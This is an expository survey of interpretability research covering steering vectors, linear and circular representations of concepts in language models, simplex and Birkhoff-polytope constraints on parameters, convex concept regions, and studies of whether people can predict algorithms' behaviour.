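The formula for the log-odds follows from how the model is built, but whether word pairs share a direction has to be tested. Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. For 26 of them, the pairs lined up with a common direction much better than random pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. The French-to-Spanish direction, used as a probe, also separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, while the male-to-female direction did not separate them. In a steering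 example, the most likely word after "Long live the" was "king". Adding 0.1 times the male-to-female vector made "Queen" the most likely word, and at 0.4 "king" had dropped out of the top five.

### Why the whole model isn't linear

A probe is linear in the activations, but a person predicting the output usually has only the text, and the probe is not linear in the text. The exact result for steering holds only at the last step, but researchers usually steer at a middle layer, which Park and colleagues didn't study.

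*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) describes what happens after a steering vector is added to the hidden state. Each later block rescales the hidden state, passes it through attention (which brings in information from other tokens) and a small neural network, and adds the results back. The steering vector remains in the sum to the end, but it also changes the output of these nonlinear steps.

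Rescaling alone is enough to stop a push's effect from growing in proportion to its size. Suppose a layer divides each vector by its length. The vector (3, 4) becomes (0.60, 0.80). Adding (3, 0) first gives (6, 4), which becomes (0.83, 0.55), and adding (3, 0) again gives (9, 4), which becomes (0.91, 0.41). The first push raises the first number by 0.23, and the second push raises it by only 0.08. After a very large push, the result is close to (1, 0) from any starting point. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved a similar result for a whole transformer, the standard type of language model. At very large push strengths, the output no longer depends on the prompt, so it would be easy to predict but useless.

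### How the effect grows

At moderate strengths, single words and whole concepts behave differently. Suppose a model is choosing between "table", "happy" and "ecstatic", with weights of 16, 4 and 1, and that each unit of a "joy" vector doubles the weight of "happy", quadruples that of "ecstatic" and leaves "table" alone. The probabilities are then:

| Strength | "table" | "happy" | "ecstatic" | Both joy words |
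|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 19% | 5% | 24% |
| 1 | 57% | 29% | 14% | 43% |
| 2 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 67% |
| 3 | 14% | 29% | 57% | 86% |
| 4 | 5% | 19% | 76% | 95% |

As the strength increases, the concept becomes steadily more likely along an S-shaped curve, but "happy" rises and then falls as "ecstatic" overtakes it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that both patterns occur in a simplified model where each concept is a set of words. They then tested 11 real language models on 12 concepts, including joy, mathematics and medicine. At each strength, they sampled 32 continuations of each of 12 prompts and used another language model to judge whether the concept was present. The curves were mostly S-shaped. In some exceptions, punctuation became the most likely next token and the text became incoherent.

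Steering also made all the models worse at predicting ordinary text. According to the theory, when steering is weak, this effect grows with the square of the steering strength, so doubling the strength roughly quadruples the effect.

Knowing about the S-shaped curve lets someone predict that more steering will eventually stop helping, but not at what strength. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) sorts steered outputs into under-steered, successful and over-steered, and finds that the range of successful strengths differs in position and width between concepts. With one steering method, a Llama model needed less than a twentieth of the strength that two other models needed.

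In *From Stories to Features* (2026), increasing the steering strength fivefold, from 0.1 to 0.5, raised the share of concept-related words in Qwen3-8B's responses only from 2.26% to 3.99%. The average steering score rose from 1.19 to 1.35, and nearly all of that gain had occurred by a strength of 0.25. Concept pairs with a larger increase in concept-related words had only slightly better scores (a correlation of 0.36).

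Steering sometimes changes a model's activations but hardly affects its text. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) steered two models toward mathematical concepts. In the smaller one, the internal measurement of the concept moved in the intended direction for 36 of 53 concepts, but the concept's name still appeared at most once in 10,000 words. Stronger steering made the text incoherent.

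### Reading a concept and changing it

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of the first two claims. It covers 500 concepts and two Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For detection, each method had to rank texts that contained a concept above texts that didn't. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For steering, a language model gave each response separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for expressing the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is 0 if any of them is 0.

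| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The difference in means is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. A sparse autoencoder learns many directions from unlabeled activations and represents each activation as a sum of a few of them. Prompting means asking the model to include the concept.

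In tests by Wu and colleagues, the linear probe was almost the best method for detecting concepts but one of the worst for steering, so finding a concept along a line isn't enough to predict what pushing along that line will do. They tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, chose the best on half of the test instructions and scored it on the rest. With every method, larger vectors made the model follow instructions less well. In the earlier layers, the concept became stronger and then weaker as the vectors grew.

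Some of the low scores may come from badly chosen directions. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labeled examples to select and label the autoencoder's directions, which then steered nearly as well as LoRA, a fine-tuning method that scored 0.615 in the original comparison. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) predicts which concepts will respond to steering by measuring how closely a concept's direction at a given layer lines up with the model's output words. Across 24 families of concepts, this measure had correlations of 0.72 to 0.87 with the strength of steering, but a researcher has to calculate it from the activations.

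### One vector, many inputs

An average effect can hide large differences between prompts. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured the effect of steering separately for each prompt. They tested two chat models on 40 sets of two-choice questions, mostly about personality and opinions. For each set, they averaged the difference in activations between the desired answer and the other one. They added this vector to the activations for new questions at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a straight line to the log-odds of the desired answer. The slope measures how well steering works.

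In all 40 sets, the slope varied widely between questions, and on some questions it was negative, meaning that steering made the desired answer less likely. In several sets this happened on almost half of the questions. For example, if a vector had a slope of 3 on half of the questions and −1 on the others, its average slope would be 1, and a prediction based on that average would get the direction of the effect wrong half the time.

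Some of the variation came from answer labels unrelated to the concept. The slope often depended on whether the desired answer was labeled A or B, or was "Yes" or "No", even though Tan and colleagues had balanced these labels in the data used to make the vector. The favored label differed from one set to another, so a person would have to learn it for each concept.

A steering vector's average effect in a new setting could be predicted fairly well, and much better than its effect on a single question. Concepts that were easy to steer in one model tended to be easy to steer in the other (a correlation of 0.77). They also tended to stay easy to steer with added instructions in the prompt, with correlations of 0.89 for Llama 2 and 0.69 for Qwen 1.5.

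Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 similar sets with the same Llama model. Steering was more reliable when the differences used to compute the vector pointed in similar directions, and when the activations for the two answers were well separated along the vector. Braun concludes that steering fails when a straight line is a poor approximation of how the model represents the behavior. Tan and colleagues suggest that a set of questions may instead mix several behaviors that the model treats separately. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) proposes that the best steering direction depends on the input. All three would make steering unreliable, and Braun's correlations can't distinguish between them.

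The third claim, that concepts combine by addition, also holds only approximately. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) removed different combinations of a sparse autoencoder's features and measured how the model's behavior changed. Adding up the separate effects worked better for these features than for rotated versions of the same directions, so the autoencoder's directions were not arbitrary. But including interactions between pairs of features improved the ranking of new combinations in all 18 settings. With 20 features, there are up to 190 such interactions to track.

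### Days and months in a circle

Some concepts don't lie along a single line at all. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the months too. If Monday is day 0, day k lies near

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

in a suitable plane. Engels and colleagues note that this is still linear in one sense, because the circle lies in a flat plane and the model can add that plane's contribution to everything else. But no single direction runs from Monday to Sunday.

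To test whether models use the circle on which they represent the days of the week, researchers gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They moved the starting day's representation to another point on the circle and replaced the rest of that token's activation with an average. In early layers, this pushed the model toward the new answer almost as strongly as replacing the whole activation did. Someone who knows about the circle can predict the effect of such a change. For example, moving Monday to Thursday should change the answer from Wednesday to Saturday.

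When the days of the week lie evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, steering in a straight line from Monday to Thursday cuts through the inside of the circle, and the midpoint of that line is only 0.22 from the center. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) finds that following the curve instead moves the output smoothly from one answer to the other.

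People have no trouble with the curve, because they already know that the week repeats. Five days after Friday is Wednesday, and nobody needs a cosine to work that out. The circle is therefore a good counterexample to the idea that a structure has to be linear for people to grasp it. It is less useful for predicting what a model will answer, as the number of correct answers shows:

| Model | Days (of 49) | Months (of 144) |
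|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Llama answers 143 of the 144 month problems correctly, so a person could predict those answers by working out the right month, without knowing about the circle. Mistral gets 18 of the 49 day problems wrong, and a person can't tell from the circle which ones. GPT-2 has the circles too, but its answers are about as accurate as random guesses. Llama and Mistral also fail when the same kind of problem is written as plain arithmetic, such as 5 + 3 (mod 7), so knowing the shape of a representation isn't enough to predict when the model will use it.

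Engels and colleagues found few other shapes like this, and they don't know whether such shapes are rare or their method missed them. They also found that "very early on Monday" lies a little toward Sunday, as if the circle represented continuous time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) tests whether such in-between points reflect movement around the circle or only the effect of the surrounding words. It takes thousands of natural passages that end in a weekday and swaps in each of the seven days while keeping the rest of the text the same.

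### Categories as simplices

A category such as "animal" has no natural opposite, so it doesn't fit a direction like the one from male to female. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* represents a feature such as "is an animal" as a vector with a definite length as well as a direction. A category with several members is then a polytope with one corner for each member, usually a simplex, such as a triangle for mammals, birds and fish or a tetrahedron if reptiles are added. The theory also predicts right angles between certain vectors at different levels of a hierarchy. The researchers tested the theory on more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database of word meanings, in Gemma and LLaMA-3 models.

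*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on LessWrong, objects that these polytopes and right angles turn up practically everywhere, even where they shouldn't. Simplices are common because any three points that aren't on one line form a triangle, and any four that aren't in one plane form a tetrahedron. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the vectors for "mammal", "stapler", "Tuesday" and "jealousy" would almost certainly form a tetrahedron too. A simplex is therefore little evidence about meaning unless the positions of its corners also help predict something else, such as how the model treats a new animal.

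Even a meaningful simplex would not be enough to predict most of a model's behavior. Someone who knows that a model has separate corners for mammals and birds still can't tell from that alone which corner the prompt "It laid an egg and then" will move the activations toward.

### What directions do for researchers

Directions are still useful. Single units and polytopes are hard to interpret, but a direction for a concept is easy to find. In AxBench, 144 labeled examples per concept and some averaging were enough to build a detector that no other method clearly beat. Wu and colleagues later released sets of directions for about 16,000 concepts. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes linear representations of places, dates and the truth of statements. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) reports switching a model's answers from English to Mandarin and its code from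 Python to JavaScript by adding vectors.

Directions are also easy to compare, since the angle between two of them is a single number. But Park and colleagues showed that the space can be stretched in ways that change the angles without changing any output probability. They therefore proposed measuring angles so that concepts that can vary independently, such as language and gender, are at right angles.

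*From Weights to Activations* (2026) argues that steering works even if linearity is only approximate or local, as long as there are places in the model where adding a vector has a predictable effect. That is a reasonable standard for a researcher, who can try several strengths and keep the best, but someone who has to predict the output in advance can't do that.

Most studies with people have not measured how well they can predict a model's behavior. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026), 190 participants gave more than 7,000 ratings of steered texts. As the steering strength increased, they perceived more of the intended emotion for five of six emotions, and the texts became less clear. Participants rated the texts after reading them, so these ratings did not test prediction. *DimSteer* (2026) gave 16 people sliders for adjusting a draft, and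 *Steerable Chatbots* (2025) gave 14 people ways to steer a chatbot toward their preferences. Both asked about things like control and satisfaction, but neither tested whether users could predict what a setting would produce before trying it. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), participants spent 30 minutes looking for features linked to a news classifier's answers and mistakes, but the task was open-ended and did not score predictions.

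*C²R* (2026) includes a small study that comes closest to a forecasting test. Three people each made 450 predictions about whether a sparse autoencoder's feature would be active, and their judgments matched the language model GPT-5-mini's 97.3% of the time. But they were predicting a number inside the model, and as with the mathematical concepts, such a number can change while the text stays almost the same.

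## Convex sets of parameters and convex regions for concepts

Researchers usually look for meaningful directions in models that are already trained and weren't designed to be interpretable. In *Interpretable by Design*, the LessWrong post quoted in the first section, Ronak Mehta proposes restricting a model's parameters from the start to a convex set with clearly marked corners. In a different use of convexity, some cognitive scientists hold that natural concepts form convex regions in people's minds, and researchers have begun to look for such regions in neural networks.

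### Restricting parameters to a simplex

Mehta begins with a single numerical parameter. If it can take any value, a reader can only compare that value with others, and even a large value has no fixed meaning because a larger one is always possible. If the parameter has to lie between 0 and 1, the reader can use the two ends as reference points, see which is closer and, if necessary, round to it.

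With several numbers, limiting their size doesn't guarantee that any point stands out. On a ball, none does, because the surface is smooth and connected. Mehta therefore wants a shape whose extreme points are separate from one another. An n-dimensional cube has such points, but Mehta considers 2ⁿ of them too many to interpret. The simplex, where nonnegative numbers add up to 1, has only one corner for each number. For three numbers, the corners are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and every other point is a weighted average of these.

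For matrices, Mehta suggests the Birkhoff polytope, where the entries are nonnegative and every row and column adds up to 1. In the 2 × 2 case, a single number a between 0 and 1 determines the whole matrix:

| | |
|---|---|
| a | 1 − a |
| 1 − a | a |

At one corner, a is 1 and the matrix leaves a pair of numbers unchanged. At the other, a is 0 and the matrix swaps them. If a is 0.7, the matrix turns (10, 2) into (7.6, 4.4). The corners of larger Birkhoff polytopes are also permutations, which only reorder their inputs. In a reply to a reader, Mehta imagines a network in which each layer is a permutation and complex behavior comes from combining the permutations.

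### Do corners and convexity help a reader?

The apartment formula shows that people don't need limits on a number to understand it. Its weights of 5 and 40 have no upper limit, but anyone who knows that they are thousands of dollars per square meter and per bathroom can use them. Rescaling them to add up to 1 gives about 0.11 and 0.89. A bathroom still counts for eight times as much as a square meter, but a person would have to multiply the weights by 45 to predict a price. The simplex also rules out negative weights, such as the one on the number of rooms in the eight-input apartment model.

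Weights at a corner of the simplex make a formula easier to use. Suppose a point in the simplex gives the weights on the inputs 4, 7 and 2. The weights (0, 1, 0) give 7, and only the second input matters. The weights (0.31, 0.36, 0.33) give 1.24 + 2.52 + 0.66 = 4.42, which takes three multiplications, and every input matters. Rounding these weights to the nearest corner gives 7 again, which is much too high. Treating them as equal and averaging the inputs gives 4.33, which is much closer.

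Discussing a similar shape that has both positive and negative corners, Mehta concedes that interior points are hard to interpret. He hopes that the simplex will do better because training can push some entries to 0 and keep them there. Without that push, a point is unlikely to be near a corner. In a simplex with 1,000 entries, the largest entry of a randomly chosen point averages about 0.0075, compared with 1 at a corner.

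Convexity makes the set harder to interpret. The three corners alone are not a convex set, so requiring convexity adds the points between them, which are the mixtures that are hard to interpret. Mehta wants convexity because researchers will probably need to search or optimize over the set. The argument for linearity is similar, since sets with flat sides are simple to write down and "significantly easier to optimize over". These properties help a computer, and they could help people indirectly by making it practical to train a model that ends up at a corner. But the zeros would then make the model easy to use, as they do in any sparse linear model. The weights (0, 7.3, 0) lie outside the simplex and are almost as easy to use as (0, 1, 0).

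Interior points of the Birkhoff polytope are also hard to interpret because each is a mixture of permutations, often in more than one way, so a reader can't always tell which permutations it combines. For example, the 3 × 3 matrix whose entries are all 1/3 is the average of three rotations (moving every item along by zero, one or two places), but it is also the average of three swaps, each of which exchanges two items and leaves the third alone. The number of corners also grows quickly, from 2 for a 2 × 2 matrix to 24 for 4 × 4 and 3,628,800 for 10 × 10, although a permutation is easy to read without a list of the others.

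Keeping a network's numbers in the simplex is difficult. The usual method is softmax, which replaces each number x with eˣ and divides by the total. Mehta points out that applying softmax repeatedly pushes a vector toward equal entries. Three rounds turn (0, 1, 0) into about (0.32, 0.36, 0.32), so a perfectly clear vector becomes almost the same as the hard-to-read one above. Softmax also takes more computation than the steps it would replace, and it weakens the gradients used in training. Mehta and collaborators were exploring such networks when the post appeared, and early results suggested they would not be easy to build.

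### The Birkhoff polytope in DeepSeek's models

DeepSeek has used the Birkhoff polytope in much larger networks, but for stability rather than readability. In most language models, a single vector for each token passes from layer to layer, and each layer adds its output to that vector. Hyper-connections replace the single vector with several parallel ones, called streams, which a small matrix mixes at each layer. The original design puts no limits on these matrices, so their effects can compound across layers. In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that the combined matrices in a model with 27 billion parameters could amplify a signal by a factor of about 3,000. An increase of 10% at each of 84 steps would be enough to produce that amplification.

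Xie and colleagues' manifold-constrained hyper-connections keep each mixing matrix in the Birkhoff polytope, the convex set of square matrices with nonnegative entries whose rows and columns each sum to 1. Each new stream is then a weighted average of the old streams, so it can't be larger than the largest of them. Multiplying two such matrices gives another one, so the limit holds for any number of layers. The method makes all the entries positive, then rescales the columns and rows in turn, 20 times. The result is approximate, so the largest amplification was about 1.6 instead of 1. With four streams, training took 6.7% longer. Xie and colleagues report stable training and better benchmark scores, but they don't claim that the matrices are easier for people to read.

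Repeated mixing draws the streams toward their average. If the 2 × 2 matrix with a = 0.7 acts on (10, 2) twice, the streams become (7.6, 4.4) and then (6.64, 5.36). Their average stays at 6, while the gap between them shrinks to 40% of its previous size each time. After ten layers it would be less than 0.001. In *The Birkhoff Geometry of Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, Li, Sha and Yang (2026) proved more generally that mixing always preserves the streams' average and that only permutations preserve all the differences between streams. A long series of matrices from the interior of the polytope therefore comes close to averaging all the streams, whatever the individual matrices are.

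Permutations are thus useful because they preserve information, and training may bring the mixing matrices close to a permutation. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, examined DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters and 43 layers. In roughly the second half of the network, most of the mixing matrices were close to the identity, the permutation that leaves every stream in place. Replacing these late matrices with the exact identity raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 1.9%. Doing the same in the first half raised it by 41%, so the mixing there matters. How the early matrices vary from token to token matters little, because replacing each one with its average raised perplexity by only 0.2%.

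This gives some support to Mehta's view of corners, because it is nearly correct to say that the late layers don't mix the streams. But it isn't clear that the constraint led training to the corner. Li and colleagues showed that, under the usual way of training these matrices, the distance to a corner shrinks only in inverse proportion to time, so each halving of the distance takes about as long as all the training before it. Matrices also leave a corner slowly. Zhao and colleagues say that we can't tell from the finished model how its late matrices came to be near the identity.

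Even a complete description of the mixing would not let us predict the model's text, since each matrix has only 16 entries and the rest of the network is unchanged. The extra streams may also make the network harder to study. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) notes that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and don't transfer directly to several. According to *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (2026), two streams can contain similar representations but affect the output by very different amounts.

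No published experiment seems to have tested whether simplex or Birkhoff constraints help people predict a model. The closest evidence is from the apartment experiments, where people predicted a model better when it had fewer weights. This favors the corners of these convex sets, where few weights are nonzero, but it applies equally to a model with no convex constraint.

### Concepts as convex regions

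The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors describes concepts as regions in a space of qualities. Colors, for example, vary in hue, brightness and saturation, so each shade is a point in a three-dimensional space, and similar shades are close together. He hypothesizes that natural concepts, which many languages have words for and people learn without much instruction, form convex regions. If two shades are both red, every shade between them should be red too.

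Tětková and colleagues summarize several reasons for expecting concepts to form convex regions. A convex region is easy to learn from a few examples, because the learner can assume that everything between them also belongs to the concept. Convexity also follows from one version of prototype theory, in which people assign an object to the concept with the nearest prototype, or typical example. The points equally far from two prototypes form a flat boundary, so each concept's region is a polytope, a convex shape with flat sides.

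A third reason comes from communication. Massimo Warglien and Gärdenfors treat a conversation as speakers adjusting what they mean in response to each other. If the possible meanings form a bounded convex set that includes its boundary, and small differences in meaning produce small adjustments, a theorem guarantees that at least one meaning needs no further adjustment. Speakers can therefore agree on such a meaning, though they may not find it.

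*A case against convexity in conceptual spaces* (Hernández-Conde, 2017) argues that all the arguments for convexity rest on controversial assumptions. The argument from prototypes, for instance, works only if distance is measured the same way for every concept. Suppose two concepts have prototypes at 0 and 3 on some scale, but the second is narrow, so distances from its prototype count double. The second concept then covers everything from 2 to 6, and the first covers everything below 2 and above 6, which is not a convex set.

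The argument also assumes ordinary straight-line distance. People may instead add up the differences on each quality, which is called city-block distance. Suppose the prototypes of two concepts are at (0, 0) and (8, 4). The point (5, 0) is 5 from the first prototype and 7 from the second, and the point (1, 8) is 9 from the first and 11 from the second, so both belong to the first concept. The point halfway between them, (3, 4), is 7 from the first prototype and 5 from the second, so it belongs to the second concept. The first concept's region is therefore not convex.

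Other objections by Hernández-Conde concern concepts that combine several qualities, because the combination can be non-convex even when each quality is convex. For example, a fruit might stay green until it is full-grown and only then turn red. Its possible sizes form a convex set, and so do its possible colors. Small green fruits and large red ones are both typical, but a medium-sized, half-red fruit never occurs. Bechberger and Kühnberger (2018), in *Formalized Conceptual Spaces with a Geometric Representation of Correlations*, replace convex regions with star-shaped ones, which only need to contain the straight line from a central point to each of their other points. The fruit's region is L-shaped, and it is star-shaped around the full-grown green fruit.

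Gärdenfors accepts that prototypes alone would justify only star-shaped regions, and presents convexity as a stronger hypothesis that experiments could refute. On this view, listing ways it might be false shows that it makes testable predictions. This is a fair reply to the claim that convexity hasn't been proved, but the hypothesis still needs evidence from studies of people.

The shape-sorting experiments give a little evidence against Gärdenfors's claim, at least for invented categories. A flat boundary can always separate two convex regions that don't overlap, so convex categories are linearly separable. But students found the non-separable categories easier to learn. Gärdenfors's claim is about natural concepts, so it could still be true, but the result makes it less likely that easy learning generally requires convexity.

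Whether a concept is convex also depends on how we represent the space. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the color "grue", which in one version means green before the year 2000 and blue afterwards. On a chart of color against time, grue occupies two opposite corners, so it isn't convex, and Gärdenfors used this to explain why it seems unnatural. But someone who described colors as "grue" and "bleen" (blue first, then green) could draw a chart on which grue is convex and green isn't. Neural networks raise the same problem because each nonlinear layer changes the representation, so a class can be split into pieces in one layer and convex in the next.

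### Measuring convexity in neural networks

Tětková and colleagues (*Nature Communications*, 2025) measured convexity in each layer in two ways. For Euclidean convexity, they took two items that a network assigns to the same class and marked ten evenly spaced points on the straight line between their activations. They then ran the rest of the network from each point. If the network also assigns eight of the ten points to that class, the pair scores 0.8. The class's score is the average over many pairs.

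Graph convexity allows curved regions. The researchers linked each item to its ten nearest neighbors and found the shortest path through these links between two items of the same class. The pair's score is the share of items on that path that belong to the class. A pair scores 1 if the two items are directly linked and 0 if no path connects them. A class that curves around another class can have high graph convexity but low Euclidean convexity.

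These scores measure something different from the polytopes of a ReLU network. The *Supplementary Materials* to the study describe an imaginary network with seven polytopes. Its zebra class spans several of them but has a graph convexity of 1, because every path between two zebras stays in the class. Its elephant class scores only 0.5. Counting polytopes would not reveal that the zebras form one connected group.

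The study covered networks for images, text, audio, medical images and human activity. For images, the researchers used the 12-layer network data2vec and 50 pictures from each of 1,000 ImageNet classes. The activity data came from 152 people who wore motion sensors on their wrists. Each network first learned general patterns from unlabeled data (pretraining) and was then fine-tuned to assign labels. To find the classes in a pretrained network, the researchers trained a linear classifier on its last layer and left the rest unchanged.

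The study found approximate convexity in all five kinds of data. It generally increased toward the later layers, and fine-tuning increased it further. Part of this is unsurprising, because the last layer has to give each class a convex region in the Euclidean sense. More interestingly, pretrained networks already showed convexity before they were trained on the labels.

Convexity in a pretrained network also helped predict how well the network would recognize a class after fine-tuning. Across the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the correlation between a class's average graph convexity and its later accuracy was 0.265, so convexity accounted for about 7% of the variation in accuracy between classes. When the researchers used only the last layer, the share was again 7% for images, 12% for text, 18% for medical images, 1% for audio and 69% for human activity. The relationship was statistically significant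 only when they combined all five kinds of data. The combined result is hard to interpret because the scores depend partly on the number of classes and aren't directly comparable between kinds of data.

In an article from the researchers' university, Jensen (2025) quotes Tětková's hope that such findings will lead to machines that think in ways "more comprehensible and aligned with our own". The study uses a network's activations, which most people never see, to predict how often the network will be right about a class. It doesn't predict the network's answer to a particular picture or test how well people understand the network.

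Knowing that a concept's region is convex could in principle be very useful for forward simulation, because if two points are in the region, so is every point between them. But these points are activations, and someone who knows that a network recognizes two photographs as cats has no easy way to find a third photograph whose activation lies between theirs. Blending the two photographs pixel by pixel gives a double exposure, and its activation may not lie between the other two.

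A person's concept and a model's can also both be convex and still differ. If a person calls everything from 0 to 10 "small" and a model calls everything from 0 to 20 "small", both regions are convex, but the person will mispredict the model's label for every number between 10 and 20.

### Convexity and human similarity judgments

Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, compared networks with people. They used 4.7 million human choices, in each of which a person saw three pictures of objects and picked the odd one out. For a network, they found the two pictures whose activations pointed in the most similar directions and counted the third as its choice. Guessing would agree with people 33.3% of the time. People agree with one another 67.2% of the time, so a network can't be expected to do much better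 than that.

The researchers tested three kinds of image network (ViT, BEiT and data2vec), each in two sizes, before and after fine-tuning. They measured graph convexity for 27 broad object categories, for which random labels would score about 4%. In the first half of the networks, convexity and agreement with people rose together, with a strong positive correlation. In the later layers, the correlation was mostly positive for pretrained networks but strongly negative for fine-tuned ones.

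The table shows the scores in the last layer, before and after fine-tuning.

| Network | Convexity before | Convexity after | Agreement before | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT base | 56.5% | 72.5% | 34.7% | 41.3% |
| ViT large | 58.7% | 68.3% | 34.5% | 44.5% |
| BEiT base | 20.5% | 64.8% | 37.0% | 38.3% |
| BEiT large | 20.2% | 71.7% | 37.0% | 36.3% |
| data2vec base | 40.2% | 66.3% | 41.2% | 33.8% |
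| data2vec large | 57.7% | 71.8% | 41.8% | 35.4% |

Fine-tuning made every network's categories more convex, by 27 percentage points on average, but agreement with human similarity judgments rose in three networks and fell in three. Before fine-tuning, the larger ViT had the highest convexity, yet its agreement with human judgments was barely above chance. These results cover only the last layer, and agreement was usually highest in the middle layers, but they show that a network can have fairly convex categories without matching human similarity judgments.

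Dorszewski and colleagues also tested whether increasing agreement with the human choices would increase convexity. They used those choices to fit linear transformations of the activations after each network's first, middle and last layers. In the last layer of the pretrained networks, this raised agreement by an average of 13.7 points and convexity by an average of 3.1 points, with convexity rising in five of the six networks. In most of the fine-tuned networks, convexity fell slightly.

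The researchers applied this transformation only to the activations they measured and didn't feed the results back into the networks, so the networks' answers stayed the same. Agreement with people can therefore rise by 14 points without changing the behavior a person would have to predict. If the transformation is reversible, Euclidean convexity can't have changed either, because reversible transformations of this kind keep straight lines straight. The graph score changed because stretching the space gives some items new nearest neighbors.

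Agreement in similarity judgments might still help people guess a network's categories. If a network represents limes and lemons as similar, as people do, it will probably often mistake limes for lemons, and someone who knows that a picture shows a lime will have a good second guess at the network's answer. If it represents limes as more similar to tennis balls, its mistakes will be harder to predict. Researchers could test this by taking two equally accurate networks, one of which agrees more with people's similarity judgments, and asking participants to predict both networks' answers to pictures that the networks get wrong. The participants who made the 4.7 million choices judged only the pictures and did not predict any network's answers.

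## Complex systems that people predict well, and simple ones they do not

Anyone who sees a clear photograph of a cat can predict that a good image classifier will answer "cat", without knowing anything about the classifier's layers or activations. They use their own concept of a cat, which usually agrees with the classifier's answers. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, tested when this kind of prediction works, using algorithms that rank social media posts.

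### Twenty-five ways to rank a feed

The researchers recruited 1,250 people in the United States and assigned each person one of 25 ranking algorithms. Participants first studied a feed of political posts from Twitter/X, each with its text, date and numbers of likes, replies, retweets and views. The upper part of the feed came from the top eighth of the algorithm's ranking and the lower part from the bottom eighth. Nobody told participants how the algorithm worked. They then saw pairs of new posts and chose the one they thought the algorithm would rank higher. After ten practice pairs with feedback, they judged 30 more pairs without feedback and earned 10 cents for each correct answer beyond 15.

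Popowski and colleagues proposed that people can predict an algorithm if and only if it meets three conditions. First, the concept behind it must be available, meaning that it comes to mind easily in that setting. Popularity is available because every post shows its likes, unlike the number of bananas its author ate that day. Second, the concept must be compact enough for people to treat as one idea. Likes, views and retweets can merge into "engagement", while likes minus toxicity plus recency remains a list of separate things. Third, the algorithm must be aligned, meaning that its results match those people would get by applying the concept themselves. A ranking by humor would often fail here because people disagree about what is funny.

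Five of the 25 algorithms show how the conditions work:

| Ranking | Available | Compact | Aligned | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likes | yes | yes | yes | about 80% or more |
| Writing quality, as scored by GPT-4o | yes | yes | yes | about 80% or more |
| Most first-person pronouns | no | yes | yes | about 60% or less |
| (Likes − 20 × retweets) / views | yes | no | yes | about 60% or less |
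| How caring the post is, as scored by a less accurate model | yes | yes | no | about 60% or less |

Participants averaged 85% correct on the five algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% on the other 20, where guessing would give 50%. The lowest score among the five was 79.6%, and the highest among the 20 was 61.6%. In the statistical analysis, meeting all three conditions multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 6.2, beyond the effects of the conditions singly or in pairs, none of which was statistically significant.

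Nobody could do GPT-4o's calculations by hand, yet people predicted its rankings of posts by writing quality and by how factual they sound with at least 79.6% accuracy. Ranking posts by their number of first-person pronouns takes only a linear formula, with a weight of 1 for words like "I" and "me" and 0 for all others, but people predicted that ranking with no more than about 60% accuracy. Ranking by likes is also linear, and people predicted it better than they predicted any other algorithm, so linearity can't explain the difference in accuracy between the two.

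### Are the conditions necessary and sufficient?

The conditions are sufficient partly by definition. If a person has found the concept behind a ranking, and applying it gives the same results as the algorithm, the person's predictions must be right. The experiment also showed that people can often find such a concept within minutes, from examples alone. Finding the concept was the hard part, since participants whose description of the ranking fully matched the real rule were right 97.5% of the time, compared with 55% for those whose description was completely wrong. Only 133 people gave a full or close match, and 125 of them had algorithms that met all three conditions. Participants who didn't find the rule tended to fall back on familiar features. When likes, views and similar counts played no part in the ranking, 44% of participants still thought they did.

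People could also score well with a wrong idea of the rule. For every algorithm except the one that ranked by likes, most participants described something other than the real rule. Putting the less toxic post first would have matched GPT-4o's writing-quality ranking for 85% of the pairs compared, so high accuracy on that ranking doesn't prove that people and GPT-4o agree about good writing. Two people with the pronoun ranking got nearly perfect scores by moving posts that were 15 to 17 days old down the feed, which worked only because of a coincidence in the sample.

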